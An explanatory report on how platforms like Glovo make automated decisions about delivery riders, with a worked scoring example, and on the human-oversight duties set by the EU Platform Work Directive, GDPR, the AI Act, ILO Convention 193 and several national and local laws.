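# Human review of automated decisions about gig workers: checking outputs, recording deviations and correcting the system

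## How platforms make decisions about gig workers, and where people come in

Human review of automated decisions about gig workers means that people check, and where necessary change, the decisions a company's software makes about those who work through its app. A gig worker is anyone who gets paid work through a digital labour platform, whether the law treats them as an employee or as self-employed. The platform is the company that runs the app or website. Some platforms arrange work in a particular place, such as taxi rides or food delivery, and others arrange remote work, such as writing and graphic design.

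On a platform, software does much of what a shift manager does elsewhere. It assigns jobs, calculates pay, scores workers and locks accounts. Researchers call this algorithmic management. In *Should we ban automated decisions?*, the Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2025) reprints a broad definition from an earlier article he wrote with four colleagues. It covers both collecting information about people's work and using it to "support, augment, or fully automate" decisions about their working conditions.

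*The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026) cites a government estimate of 7.7 million gig workers in India in 2020–21 and a projection of 23.5 million by 2029–30. Counts of gig workers vary by source, even for one trade in one country. In Italy, the platforms' trade association puts the number of food delivery riders at about 30,000, according to the union NIdiL CGIL's *La condizione di lavoro dei rider del food delivery* (2025). Yet Foodinho, the Italian company of the Spanish delivery app Glovo, alone had 36,545 active couriers in 2022, according to *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali. In February 2026, prosecutors spoke of up to 40,000 riders at Foodinho, according to GPA's *[Italy] Glovo makes deal with prosecutors to hike riders' pay 40%* (2026).

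Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. Foodinho counted everyone who had delivered at least one order since January, including people who tried the job for a week and left. Adding the companies' totals together also counts some riders more than once, since 55% of the riders in the union's survey worked for more than one platform.

### What the software decides, and what a mistake costs

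Foodinho explained most of its automated decisions to inspectors from the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali in 2022 and 2023. At that time, riders had to book delivery shifts, or slots, in advance. The booking calendar opened on Mondays and Thursdays at 4 p.m., and riders with higher scores got in first. Some slots in Rome and Milan filled up every day, so a rider with a wrongly low score could lose hours of work. *The delivery apps making gig work a 'digital wild west'* (The Star, 2022) describes how about a dozen riders in the town of Rieti lost their whole income when outside apps bypassed the booking systems and let other workers pay for jobs.

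Inside a slot, a second program matched orders to riders. It used the rider's vehicle and position, the distances to the restaurant and on to the customer, and the charge left in the rider's phone. A bad match wastes minutes, which matters because most of these riders earn by the delivery. Over half of the riders whom NIdiL CGIL surveyed earned between €2 and €4 gross per delivery, with nothing extra for waiting.

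Software also calculates pay. If it repeatedly gets distances wrong, a rider can lose a few cents each time and may never notice. Only 12.9% of the surveyed riders said they understood how the price of a delivery was calculated. Penalties are easier to notice and can cost workers more. In India, Kumar and Narayanan interviewed 16 workers and 21 other people close to the industry, and heard of penalties for delays caused by traffic and deductions large enough to wipe out a week's income.

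Customer ratings harm workers indirectly, by feeding into other decisions. Glovo's customers gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Riders could see the results but not which order a thumbs down referred to, so it was very hard for them to reply that the restaurant had been late with that order. The inspectors also found a separate "rating" in the app's data, fixed at 4.5 for every courier in Italy. Foodinho's representatives could not at first explain this rating, which was left over from an older version of the app. Reviewers can only check ratings they know about, although this one did no obvious harm.

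Platforms flag possible fraud by searching for suspicious patterns. Foodinho, for example, searched for riders who had booked two slots on different days in under a second, which suggests a bot. It also searched for people whose two accounts were working in different cities at the same time, which suggests that someone had lent out an account. Foodinho gave suspected riders six days to respond and suspended their accounts in the meantime, so even riders who were cleared could lose most of a week's earnings.

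Identity checks compare a selfie with a stored photograph, and a rider who failed Foodinho's check could not book slots. A bug closed the app halfway through the check and the system recorded a failed attempt, so riders who had done nothing wrong faced a block. The company had to suspend the checks while it fixed the bug.

A block temporarily suspends a worker's access to the platform, while a deactivation closes the account, usually for good. Foodinho's system blocked riders automatically for reasons such as carrying too much of the customers' cash or having an expired document. In 2022 the company recorded 53,861 blocks and 6,369 deactivations in Italy, or more than eight blocks for every deactivation. Deactivation is worse for the worker, but anyone who reviews only deactivations will miss most of the cases where a platform stops people from working.

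One in three riders in the NIdiL CGIL survey had had an account blocked, and 79.6% of those said nobody had told them why. The union collected about 500 responses, mostly where it is best organised, and riders with a grievance may well have been more willing to reply, so the one-in-three figure is weak evidence about Italian riders in general. Sampling is a less likely explanation for the high share of blocked riders who were given no reason.

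### Software that decides and software that supports a decision

A system assessment is anything the software produces about a worker or a job, such as a score, a flag, a price or a proposed block. The software makes the decision if its assessment takes effect without any action by staff, and supports a human decision if somebody has to act on the assessment first.

Glovo says it uses human review after some decisions and before others. Its *Privacy Statement for Riders*, last modified in February 2026, tells riders that algorithms choose which deliveries to offer them and calculate their pay, and that a rider who objects can ask for human review. In cases of suspected fraud, the company says a member of staff looks at the flag, writes to the rider and considers the reply before deciding what to do about the account.

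That describes a policy, and practice can differ. Foodinho had also told the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali that staff checked deactivations by hand. But when a rider did not answer within six days, a termination letter followed. For some flags, such as the one for two accounts in use at once, the authority could not see what was left for staff to judge. Foodinho made a similar argument about its scores, citing a report in which an expert had counted 198 human interventions in seven days across Italy, where thousands of riders were working. Those interventions changed existing scores or slots, and the software had assigned the scores without human help. The authority was not persuaded, which seems reasonable.

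A single case can involve both arrangements. After the rider Sebastian Galassi died in a road accident during a delivery in Florence in October 2022, an employee closed his account by hand so that nobody else could use it. The list of reasons had no entry for a death, so the employee chose "other". The system then sent Galassi a standard deactivation message. The employee's decision to close the account was reasonable, but nobody had checked what the software would do next.

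### A worked example: the excellence score

The score that governed access to Glovo's slots in Italy went by the name of "excellence score". It is a useful example because Foodinho gave the inspectors its ingredients and, for Florence, its weights. It drew on a rider's last 28 days of use of the platform, which did not have to be consecutive, and had four parameters:

- deliveries completed (45% of the score in Florence)
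- customer rating (33%)
- time worked in high-demand slots, usually three hours at dinner on Saturday and three on Sunday (17%)
- no-shows, meaning slots that the rider had booked and then not checked in for (5%)

The system did not use the raw figures. It stretched each parameter over a scale from 0 to 5, on which the lowest value among the city's riders became 0 and the highest became 5:

scaled value = 5 × (rider's value − city's lowest) ÷ (city's highest − city's lowest)

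The scale for no-shows has to be reversed, so that the fewest no-shows earn a 5. Apart from some refinements, the score was the weighted sum of the four scaled values.

Marta, an invented rider, works in Florence seven days a week, so her 28 days of use are the last four weeks. She has made 250 deliveries, and the city's riders range from 10 to 410, which gives her 5 × 240 ÷ 400 = 3.00. Her customer ratings are 96% positive, but the city's riders range from 90% to 100%, so this also earns her only 3.00. She has worked all 24 high-demand hours and has never missed a booking.

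Now suppose Marta's son has a fever on the last of those weekends. She rides at lunchtime on both days but cancels her two dinner slots in good time. Foodinho's rules let riders cancel without penalty until a minute before a slot starts. She makes 16 fewer deliveries and works six fewer high-demand hours, and her customer rating doesn't change.

| Parameter | Weight | Full four weeks | Points | Two dinners missed | Points |
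|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 45% | 250, scaled to 3.00 | 1.35 | 234, scaled to 2.80 | 1.26 |
| Customer rating | 33% | 96%, scaled to 3.00 | 0.99 | 96%, scaled to 3.00 | 0.99 |
| High-demand hours | 17% | 24, scaled to 5.00 | 0.85 | 18, scaled to 3.75 | 0.64 |
| No-shows | 5% | 0, scaled to 5.00 | 0.25 | 0, scaled to 5.00 | 0.25 |
| **Score** | | | **3.44** | | **3.14** |

Marta has lost 0.30 points. If she had failed to turn up without cancelling, she could have lost at most another 0.25 under the no-show parameter, so cancelling properly spared her the smaller of the two losses.

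The real system would probably have lowered Marta's score further. It gave more weight to recent days, and her bad weekend was the most recent. It also rescaled the total score relative to other riders in the city, as it did the parameters. If the totals in Florence ran from 1.5 to 4.5, this second rescaling would turn a loss of 0.30 into one of about 0.50. Rescaling also means that a rider's score can fall even if the rider does nothing differently. If the busiest rider in the city went from 410 deliveries to 450, Marta's original 250 would earn her 0.12 points less.

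With a lower score, she gets into the calendar later on Monday. If the weekend dinner shifts are gone by then, she will make fewer deliveries and work fewer high-demand hours. That will lower her next score, so a fever on one weekend can reduce her work for several weeks.

The rule was unfair because it took no account of why a worker was absent. A reviewer who checked Marta's deliveries, hours and arithmetic would find them correct, confirm the 3.14 and close the case. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali made the related point that delivery-based measures can disadvantage people because of their age, sex or health. *Controvento* (NIdiL CGIL, 2026) lists court rulings from Bologna and Palermo on discrimination by platforms' algorithms.

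Still, the score has some justification. When more riders want a slot than the platform needs, some rule has to choose among them, and first come, first served favours whoever has paid for a booking bot, which was more or less the problem in Rieti. A platform also has a fair interest in riders who turn up when it is busy. These reasons justify having a rule for sharing out slots, but not penalising a rider whose child is sick.

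Glovo seems to have since dropped the score. No public statement from the company says so, but the inference is fairly safe. In 2024 Foodinho told the data protection authority that it meant to drop the scaling. In January 2026 its general manager for Italy told a Milan court that the company had deleted its data on riders' shifts, starting from 19 May 2025, because it had abolished the "incentive system". The riders' lawyers found this explanation for the missing data implausible, LaPresse (2026) reported. By July 2025 another union, USB (2025), was complaining about a new "free login" system. Glovo's current privacy statement describes free login, under which riders start a session whenever they like and wait for offers, and does not mention slots or an excellence score.

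The score used to ration scarce slots. Anyone can now log in, but work is still scarce, so riders compete for orders instead, and the program that allocates orders matters more than before. USB's *Nuovo anno, stesso sfruttamento* (2026) blames the free login system for long waits and very low pay. The system was still in use in May 2026, when Glovo announced that it would raise the minimum per delivery from €2.50 to €3, according to USB's *GLOVO aumenta le tariffe?* (2026). Under the company's plan, pay also depends on how long a delivery actually takes, including the wait at the restaurant, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Labour exploitation*. The union objects that riders are still not paid for the time they spend in the street waiting for an order.

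### Four places for people

If checking Marta's case would not have helped her, someone involved at another point might have. Adams-Prassl distinguishes four places where people can come in, based on their position relative to the "loop" in which a system takes in data and produces decisions.

People **before the loop** shape the system before it goes live or changes. The 2023 article proposes that companies inform and consult workers' representatives about the design, configuration and deployment of these systems. Most companies buy the software from a supplier but usually adapt it, which is a good time to consult. When somebody chose 17% for high-demand slots in Florence, a riders' representative could have asked what would happen to people who fell ill on a Saturday.

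A person **in the loop** makes the decision, using the system's assessment as one piece of evidence. Adams-Prassl and colleagues would require this only for terminating the working relationship, because they fear that people who have to approve large numbers of decisions will tire and start to rubber-stamp them. EU law has since set a wider requirement that includes suspensions. At Foodinho, including blocks as well as deactivations would have multiplied the number of decisions needing a person by more than nine. But the difference between a block and a deactivation will matter little to a rider who has no income for a week.

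People **after the loop** handle decisions that workers contest. The article's proposal includes a written explanation, a conversation with someone who has the authority to act, a fresh look at the decision, and a correction if it was wrong. Marta could have used this route, but it would have helped her only if the reviewer had the power to leave the weekend out of her score. Individual review means examining a single decision, either before it takes effect or after the worker contests it.

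People **above the loop** look at what the system does across all workers. Their work includes periodic evaluation, a scheduled check of many decisions together. The 2023 article proposes an annual assessment of each system's effects on working conditions, with workers' representatives taking part. A rider whose score drops can't tell whether this happens to everyone who misses a weekend. The loss may also be too small to be worth a complaint, even if it affects thousands of people. Someone with the scores of all the riders in Florence could compare riders who had been ill with riders who had not, and take the result to whoever sets the weights.

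Adams-Prassl has come to doubt that there should be a general right to a human decision, partly because human intervention can make some decisions worse, and would prefer rules fitted to each kind of decision. That is a reasonable worry about putting people in the loop everywhere, but it doesn't show that people can do the same job at other points in the process. An annual assessment might well have changed the Florence weights, but too late for Marta, who needed her slots on Monday at four.

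## What the law requires of human oversight

For several years, data protection law was the main legal limit on automated decisions about gig workers in Europe. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, adds duties specific to platforms. These duties cover all four points at which Adams-Prassl sees a role for people. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before they introduce or substantially change an automated system. A person must make the decision to suspend or close an account. Workers can ask for a review afterwards, and at least every two years the platform must evaluate how its automated decisions have affected people.

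The directive binds governments, which had to turn it into national law by 2 December 2026. Most countries missed the deadline, so platforms have these duties in only a few countries so far and will get them later in the rest.

### Who the directive covers

The oversight rules protect anyone who does platform work in the EU, with or without an employment contract. The directive also makes it easier for gig workers to prove that they are employees, but a rider can ask why an account is blocked without first proving this. The rules apply wherever the company has its headquarters, and whether the worker's contract is with the platform or with an intermediary such as a fleet company.

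The rules apply to systems that "take or support" decisions with a significant effect on workers, including decisions about pay, access to jobs, working time and accounts. They therefore cover software that only recommends blocking an account, as well as software too simple to call artificial intelligence. Foodinho's excellence score, which was little more than a weighted sum, would have been covered. Sites whose main purpose is letting out property or reselling goods are not.

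Self-employed workers have less protection than employees in some respects. The directive's safety rules, which include a ban on systems that put undue pressure on people, protect only those in an employment relationship. Platforms must involve employees' representatives in the evaluation they carry out every two years, but need not involve representatives of the self-employed. Where national law provides for such representatives, they can see the results and request reviews on a worker's behalf, but only as far as personal data are concerned. A union of freelance couriers could therefore receive the evaluation of a scoring system without having a say in how the platform carried it out.

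Article 11, on explanations and review, does not apply to people who are also "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on fairness between online platforms and the businesses that sell through them. A business user offers goods or services to consumers through an online intermediation service, in a commercial or professional capacity. A self-employed plumber who finds private customers on a marketplace probably fits the definition. A translator who works only for companies does not, because companies are not consumers.

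Delivery riders are a harder case. The better reading is that Article 11 covers most of them, though a court may have to confirm this. A platform might argue that the exception applies because self-employed riders sell deliveries to the people who order dinner. But the 2019 regulation covers services that help businesses and consumers trade directly with each other, and a rider who can neither set the price nor choose the customer is hardly doing that. The exception applies only to Article 11, so even the plumber keeps the protection of Article 10, and a person must still decide whether to close the account.

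### Article 10: overseeing the system

Article 10 first requires platforms to assess, at least every two years, the impact of individual decisions taken or supported by software, including the impact on working conditions and equal treatment. Testing whether the software calculates correctly would not be enough, because Marta's score would have passed that test.

The article does not prescribe a method or a sample size, and it does not define the "involvement" of workers' representatives. Representatives should presumably take part while the evaluation is under way. A separate paragraph already obliges platforms to send them the results, so the requirement to involve them would add nothing if a platform could do the evaluation alone. Individual workers and the authorities can also get the results on request.

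Platforms must have enough staff to oversee automated decisions, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for this work. This protection matters because a reviewer who often overrides the fraud software makes work for colleagues and may cost the company money. The contact persons who explain decisions to workers under Article 11 also need competence, training and authority, but the directive does not explicitly extend the protection to them. If a platform gives the two roles to different people, those who explain decisions may be unprotected.

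Platforms must also act if their oversight reveals a high risk of discrimination, even without proof that discrimination has taken place, or if it reveals that individual decisions have infringed a worker's rights. They must take the steps necessary to prevent such decisions in future, which can mean changing the system or switching it off.

The last paragraph of Article 10 will change daily work the most. It requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, and any decision that does equivalent harm. Foodinho recorded 60,230 blocks and deactivations in Italy in 2022, or about 165 a day. If a person spent ten minutes on each, that would take over 27 hours of work a day.

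The directive is less clear about what counts as equivalent harm. A small drop in a rider's score surely does not, but a score so low that the rider never gets an order might. The directive also does not specify how much thought a human decision requires. At the least, when a rider misses a six-day deadline, a person would have to decide to send the termination letter.

### Article 11: explanation, review and correction

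Article 11 gives workers the right to a spoken or written explanation of any decision that an automated decision-making system has taken or supported. The platform must provide it without undue delay and in plain language, and name a contact person who can discuss the facts and reasons with the worker.

For more serious decisions, workers do not have to ask. The platform must send written reasons, at the latest on the day the decision takes effect, if it:

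- restricts, suspends or closes an account
- refuses to pay for work
- changes the worker's contractual status
- takes another decision with similar effects, or one on an essential aspect of the relationship

If software blocks riders mid-shift, the platform must therefore give them the reasons the same day. That would be a large change for the blocked riders in the NIdiL CGIL survey, most of whom got no reasons.

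Workers can then ask for a review, and so can representatives acting for them where national law allows it. This right covers every decision for which a worker can get an explanation, including decisions about pay and the allocation of jobs. The platform must send a precise and reasoned written reply within two weeks of receiving the request.

If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must rectify it within two weeks. This period starts from the date of the decision, not the worker's request. If the platform cannot rectify the decision, for example because the worker has already missed a week of shifts, it must offer adequate compensation. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions, so a single complaint can oblige it to change the system before the next evaluation.

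Article 11 is headed "Human review", but its paragraph on reviews does not state that a person must carry them out. The heading and the rules on contact persons make that the natural reading, though national law should ideally say so explicitly. The article also does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who made the first decision, or require the platform to lift a block during the review. A rider who turns out to be right may therefore still have spent two weeks without work.

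### Which countries met the deadline

Counts of the countries that acted in time differ slightly, mainly because they were made on different dates. The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026), a briefing from late October, found that no country had fully transposed the directive into national law. By late November, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted three: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), an Italian version of a report by the Brussels news site EUobserver, adds Lithuania, for a total of four by 2 December.

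The Hungarian news site 444, which also relies on EUobserver, reports that about ten more countries had finished consultations or published drafts, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive. According to Human Rights Watch, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft.

The European Commission can now open infringement proceedings, which may end in fines for those countries. The Brussels Times reported that on deadline day the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". Some governments may be waiting for the directive to change, since employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it.

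Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, told EUobserver that delays were not very dramatic in countries with elections, such as Denmark, Hungary and Spain. She was more worried about the Czech Republic, where she saw a serious risk that the government would use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to weaken labour law in other sectors. The directive's clause against lowering existing standards covers only those of platform workers, so it would not help a Czech factory worker.

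### Italy's decree and Estonia's bill

Italy's Legislative Decree 208/2026 took effect on the day of the deadline. Lavori Pubblici's *D.Lgs. 208/2026* (2026) explains that the decree requires an evaluation at least every two years and allows only humans to decide to suspend workers or close their accounts. A decision that breaks this rule is void, which is a stronger consequence than the directive requires, because a rider can argue that the account was never validly closed without having to show that the reasons were wrong.

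The decree also contains an exception that the directive lacks, which allows software to suspend an account for up to 72 hours to prevent fraud or unauthorised access or to protect safety. The exception was not in the draft that the government sent to parliament in July, the Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante recepimento della direttiva (UE) 2024/2831* (2026).

Italy's 72-hour exception for automatic suspensions may well conflict with the directive, which requires a human to make "any decision" to suspend an account and makes no allowance for urgency. The exception has a practical use, since an immediate block protects both the rider and the company if somebody steals the rider's login at midnight. But a platform could meet the same need by keeping someone on duty at night. Until a court settles the matter, platforms in Italy will probably use the exception. Under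 a procedure like Foodinho's, which suspended suspected riders for six days while they replied, a person would have to take over halfway through. An inspector should look for accounts that software suspends again as soon as the 72 hours run out.

Italy's decree replaces some of the directive's general wording on review with fixed periods. Platforms have 15 days to give a written explanation and 14 to answer a request for review. Reviewers must be able to change or reject the decision, according to Key4biz's *Rider, in arrivo le tutele* (2026), and the decree's protections against algorithms also cover self-employed workers. The 15-day limit is easier to enforce than "without undue delay", but it may encourage platforms to take the full 15 days over explanations they could send in one day.

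The July draft would have gone beyond the directive by giving representatives of the self-employed a part in the evaluation held every two years. Commenting on the draft in *Lavoro mediante piattaforma digitale*, Benincasa (2026) argued that Italy may choose a wider scope like this as long as it gives workers more protection than the EU minimum.

Riders who count as employees may also be able to rely on another Italian decree of 2026, on artificial intelligence, which requires an effective human decision in hiring, promotion, discipline and evaluation. According to Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*, the decree voids dismissals based purely on automated processing, even if the worker has consented.

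*Платформы довольны* (2026), an article in the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости, reports on a more modest bill that Estonia's economy ministry described in July 2026. The bill required a person to take part in dismissals, account blocks and restrictions on payments. If a platform broke this rule, the worker could demand a review, whereas in Italy the same breach makes the decision void. The Estonian wording was also looser, since somebody can "take part" in a decision by approving what the software proposes. But the ministry named payment restrictions among the decisions that need a person, while Article 10 of the directive covers them only if they do as much harm as a suspension.

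The platforms liked the Estonian bill. Wolt's head of public policy, Mindaugas Liutvinskas, welcomed the decision to add nothing to the directive and said that extra requirements would have been an unjustified administrative burden. That is a fair objection to paperwork, particularly for a company that operates in many countries, but a weaker one to making a wrongful block void, because that costs a platform nothing as long as it follows the rule.

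### What workers can rely on where the law is late

Under the settled case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a directive that a country has not transposed does not create obligations for private companies, so a rider in Berlin cannot directly sue a delivery company for breaching Article 11. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. For example, a court deciding whether a platform ended a contract fairly could take into account that no person had looked at the case.

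Workers can also claim compensation from the state for losses caused by its failure to transpose the directive. They have to show that the rule was meant to give them rights, that the breach was sufficiently serious and that it caused the damage. Such a claim is slow and expensive for a courier who has lost two weeks' income, and it will not reopen the courier's account.

The more useful law in the meantime is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which takes effect without national legislation. Article 22 gives people, whatever their employment status, the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing access to paid work will usually meet this test.

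Companies may still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the worker has explicitly agreed. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the worker obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. The GDPR therefore often allows a platform to block a worker automatically and involve a human later, whereas the directive requires a human to be involved from the start.

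In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for platforms to argue that a block is not "solely" automated because an employee approved it with a click (SCHUFA, C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated the probability that a loan applicant would repay, and a lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision.

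The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have left a gap in protection, because the agency would not have had to explain an automated decision to the applicant, and the lender might not have known how the score was calculated.

For platforms, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that a fraud score can be the real decision even if an employee formally closes the account. It does not settle every such case, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies. A platform usually runs the software and employs the reviewer, so the worker knows whom to ask. But it would be odd if a company could avoid the rule by doing the scoring in-house, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already examined whether the human role in Uber's deactivations was more than formal.

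The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. If reviewers confirm 990 of 1,000 fraud flags, that figure alone does not show whether the software is very accurate or the reviewers are not checking.

Article 22 may become more permissive. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of changes to EU digital laws, the Digital Omnibus. One change would make clear that companies, including platforms, can treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

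### The AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 treats certain AI systems used to manage work as high-risk. These include systems that allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, evaluate their performance or help to decide whether to end a working relationship. The Act divides the duties between the company that develops a system and the company that uses it, so a platform that buys its software shares them with the developer.

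The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. The Act specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output when other evidence should raise doubts. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

High-risk systems must also record events automatically while they run, and the company using them must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These logs can show what the software did but not necessarily why a reviewer agreed or disagreed with it, so a platform that wants to prove its reviews are genuine needs its own records of reviewers' reasons.

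The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed, as part of the Digital Omnibus, to move the date for systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. The agreement mainly changes the timing, and the basic duties of oversight and logging remain. It does not postpone the Platform Work Directive, so platforms cannot use the later date to justify delaying human decisions on suspensions.

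The AI Act covers only systems that meet its definition of AI, while national laws based on the directive also cover simpler software, as Lavori Pubblici notes for Italy. The AI Act might not have covered Foodinho's weighted score.

### ILO Convention No. 193

Outside the EU, the main new standard is Convention No. 193, adopted on 12 June 2026 by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls the convention the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for gig work.

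The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) deals with automated systems in Articles 13 to 15. Article 13 requires governments to make platforms tell workers, before they start, about automated systems that monitor or evaluate them or generate decisions about their work. Article 14 calls for "responsible use" of such systems, consistent with fundamental rights at work. Article 17 requires governments to prohibit suspensions, deactivations and terminations on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds, whether or not software is involved.

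Under Article 15, workers can ask for a written explanation of significant decisions that harm their working arrangements or their access to work. They can also ask for a review, "as appropriate", if a platform withholds money due to them, suspends or deactivates their account or ends their engagement. Platforms must have "appropriate human involvement" in both the explanation and the review.

The Convention's phrase is weaker than the directive because it covers only what happens after the worker has asked, not the original decision. In a country that had ratified the Convention and done no more than it requires, software could close a driver's account, and nobody would have to look at the case until the driver complained. Many drivers would not complain, because they didn't know they could or had already found other work.

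The Convention applies these rights to decisions "generated" by an automated system, while the directive also covers decisions that a system only supports. A platform whose staff click to confirm each block could argue that its decisions fall outside Article 15. The argument would be weak if the clicks were a formality, but the worker would first have to find out that they were.

The Convention does not require periodic evaluation, set a deadline in days, or protect reviewers from dismissal. It also does not oblige platforms to change a system that has produced wrong decisions. A worker who wins a review gets a remedy, but the same mistake can happen to another worker the next day. A government could add all of these requirements in its own law.

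There is still a good case for the Convention. *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (193)*, a preliminary legal analysis, argues that the Convention matters because its provisions together bring platform work within the reach of international labour standards. It points in particular to the Convention's broad scope, which generally includes the self-employed. In countries with no law on deactivation, even a loosely worded right to written reasons and a review would be a considerable gain for workers.

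Some of that wording favours platforms. Governments can take employment status into account in applying Article 15 and can exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where special problems arise. They must also protect commercially sensitive information. A treaty for countries with very different labour markets probably needed some of this flexibility. But it may not give companies the clear and predictable regulation that Liutvinskas of Wolt, speaking about the EU rules, called the most important thing, because "appropriate human involvement" could mean something different in every country that ratifies.

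The Convention is not yet in force. It takes effect twelve months after two countries have ratified it, so it cannot take effect before June 2027, and it will bind only the countries that have ratified it. In November 2026 Human Rights Watch was still urging EU governments to ratify it. Ratification would add little to human oversight for workers in a country that had properly implemented the directive.

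### Australia, Seattle and Karnataka

Some places outside the EU have focused on deactivation. Australia's Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code, in force since February 2025, sets out how platforms should warn workers, give reasons and consider their replies. Workers who are not employees but resemble them can challenge an unfair deactivation at the Fair Work Commission, a public tribunal, but only if they have worked regularly through the platform for at least six months. They normally have 21 days to apply. The tribunal can order the platform to restore access, so the final review does not rest with the company that made the decision.

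Seattle's deactivation ordinance took effect in January 2025. It generally requires platforms to give workers 14 days' notice, except in cases of serious misconduct. It also gives workers access to the records behind the decision and an internal procedure for challenging it. The notice period lets workers contest a mistake while still earning, which neither the directive nor the Convention guarantees.

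The Indian state of Karnataka passed a gig workers' welfare law in 2025. Platforms must give written reasons and 14 days' notice before ending a worker's engagement, again with an exception for serious cases, and must provide a human contact for questions. They must also inform workers about automated monitoring and decisions. Like the Convention, the law has no equivalent of the evaluation that the directive requires every two years.

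### Who must review what, when and for whom

| Law | Who reviews or decides | What | When | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(1) | Trained and protected platform staff, with workers' representatives | The effects of decisions that software takes or supports | At least every two years | All platform workers, including the self-employed |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | A human being | Restriction, suspension or termination of an account or contract, and equivalent harm | When the decision is made | All platform workers, including the self-employed |
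| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | The platform, through staff with authority | Any decision about a worker that an automated decision-making system takes or supports | On request, with a reply within two weeks | All platform workers except business users |
| Italy, Decree 208/2026 | A human being, or the decision is void | Suspension, closure and equivalent measures | When the decision is made, except for automated suspensions of up to 72 hours; reply to a review request within 14 days | Employees and the self-employed |
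| GDPR, Article 22 | A person at the company | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | After the decision, if the worker asks | Anyone, whatever their employment status |
| AI Act | Trained staff of the company using the system | The operation of high-risk AI systems | During use, from 2 December 2027 under the agreed change | People whose work the system helps to manage |
| ILO Convention No. 193, Article 15 | The platform, with "appropriate human involvement" | Withheld pay, suspension, deactivation and termination | On request, without unreasonable delay; not yet in force | Workers of any status in ratifying countries, with limited exclusions |
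| Australia, deactivation code | The platform, then the Fair Work Commission | Deactivation | Before it takes effect, then on application, normally within 21 days | Employee-like workers with six months' regular work |
| Seattle, deactivation ordinance | The company | Deactivation | Usually 14 days' notice, then on request | App-based workers whom the ordinance covers |
| Karnataka, 2025 act | The platform, with a human contact | Termination | Usually 14 days' notice with written reasons | Platform-based gig workers |

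## Choosing, staffing and testing the reviewers

The European Union's Platform Work Directive leaves platforms to work out what competence, training, authority and protection mean for someone reviewing a queue of blocked accounts. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers a useful test. It argues that a person oversees a system effectively only if they can change the outcome, know enough about the situation, are in control of their own actions and want to prevent harm.

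### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the software flags a rider for marking an order as delivered without going to the customer's door. A reviewer who sees only "fraud risk: high" and two buttons can do little except agree or guess. To judge the case, the reviewer needs the phone's location record, the pickup and delivery times, the messages between rider and customer, and the rider's own explanation. Knowing which rule raised the flag and how often it has been wrong also helps.

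Reviewers who don't know the work will struggle to interpret the evidence. Location signals drift between tall buildings, restaurants hand over orders late, and customers give the wrong door number. Former riders already know this, so a platform would do well to hire some as reviewers. Reviewers also need to know enough employment and discrimination law to notice when the software has correctly applied a flawed rule, as in Marta's case.

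A reviewer should be able to restore an account at once, without the fraud team's approval. If approval takes two days, a rider the reviewer has already cleared loses two more days' pay. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to let a person influence a system. A "restore" button that sends a request to another department's queue comes close to being one.

Targets can discourage even well-chosen reviewers from overturning the software's decisions. A platform should not reward reviewers for agreeing with the software or for keeping the number of restored accounts low. A speed target can have the same effect less obviously. Confirming a flag takes one click, while overturning it means reading the file, so a reviewer who has to close thirty cases an hour will probably confirm most of them.

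Reviewers should not report to the managers who built or bought the software, because every override counts against those managers' product. They should still talk to the developers often, to learn what a flag measures and to tell them where it goes wrong.

It is harder to ensure that reviewers are willing to do the job well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) points out that oversight staff have to stay motivated and attentive, which depends on how the employer designs the job. A job that involves checking near-identical flags for eight hours is badly designed. Varying the work and telling reviewers how their cases turned out would probably help.

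Training should include practice with cases where the software is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, recommends training clinicians with simulations that include deliberately wrong AI advice. The exercises should include correct advice too, or trainees may learn to overturn everything.

### In-house staff or a call centre

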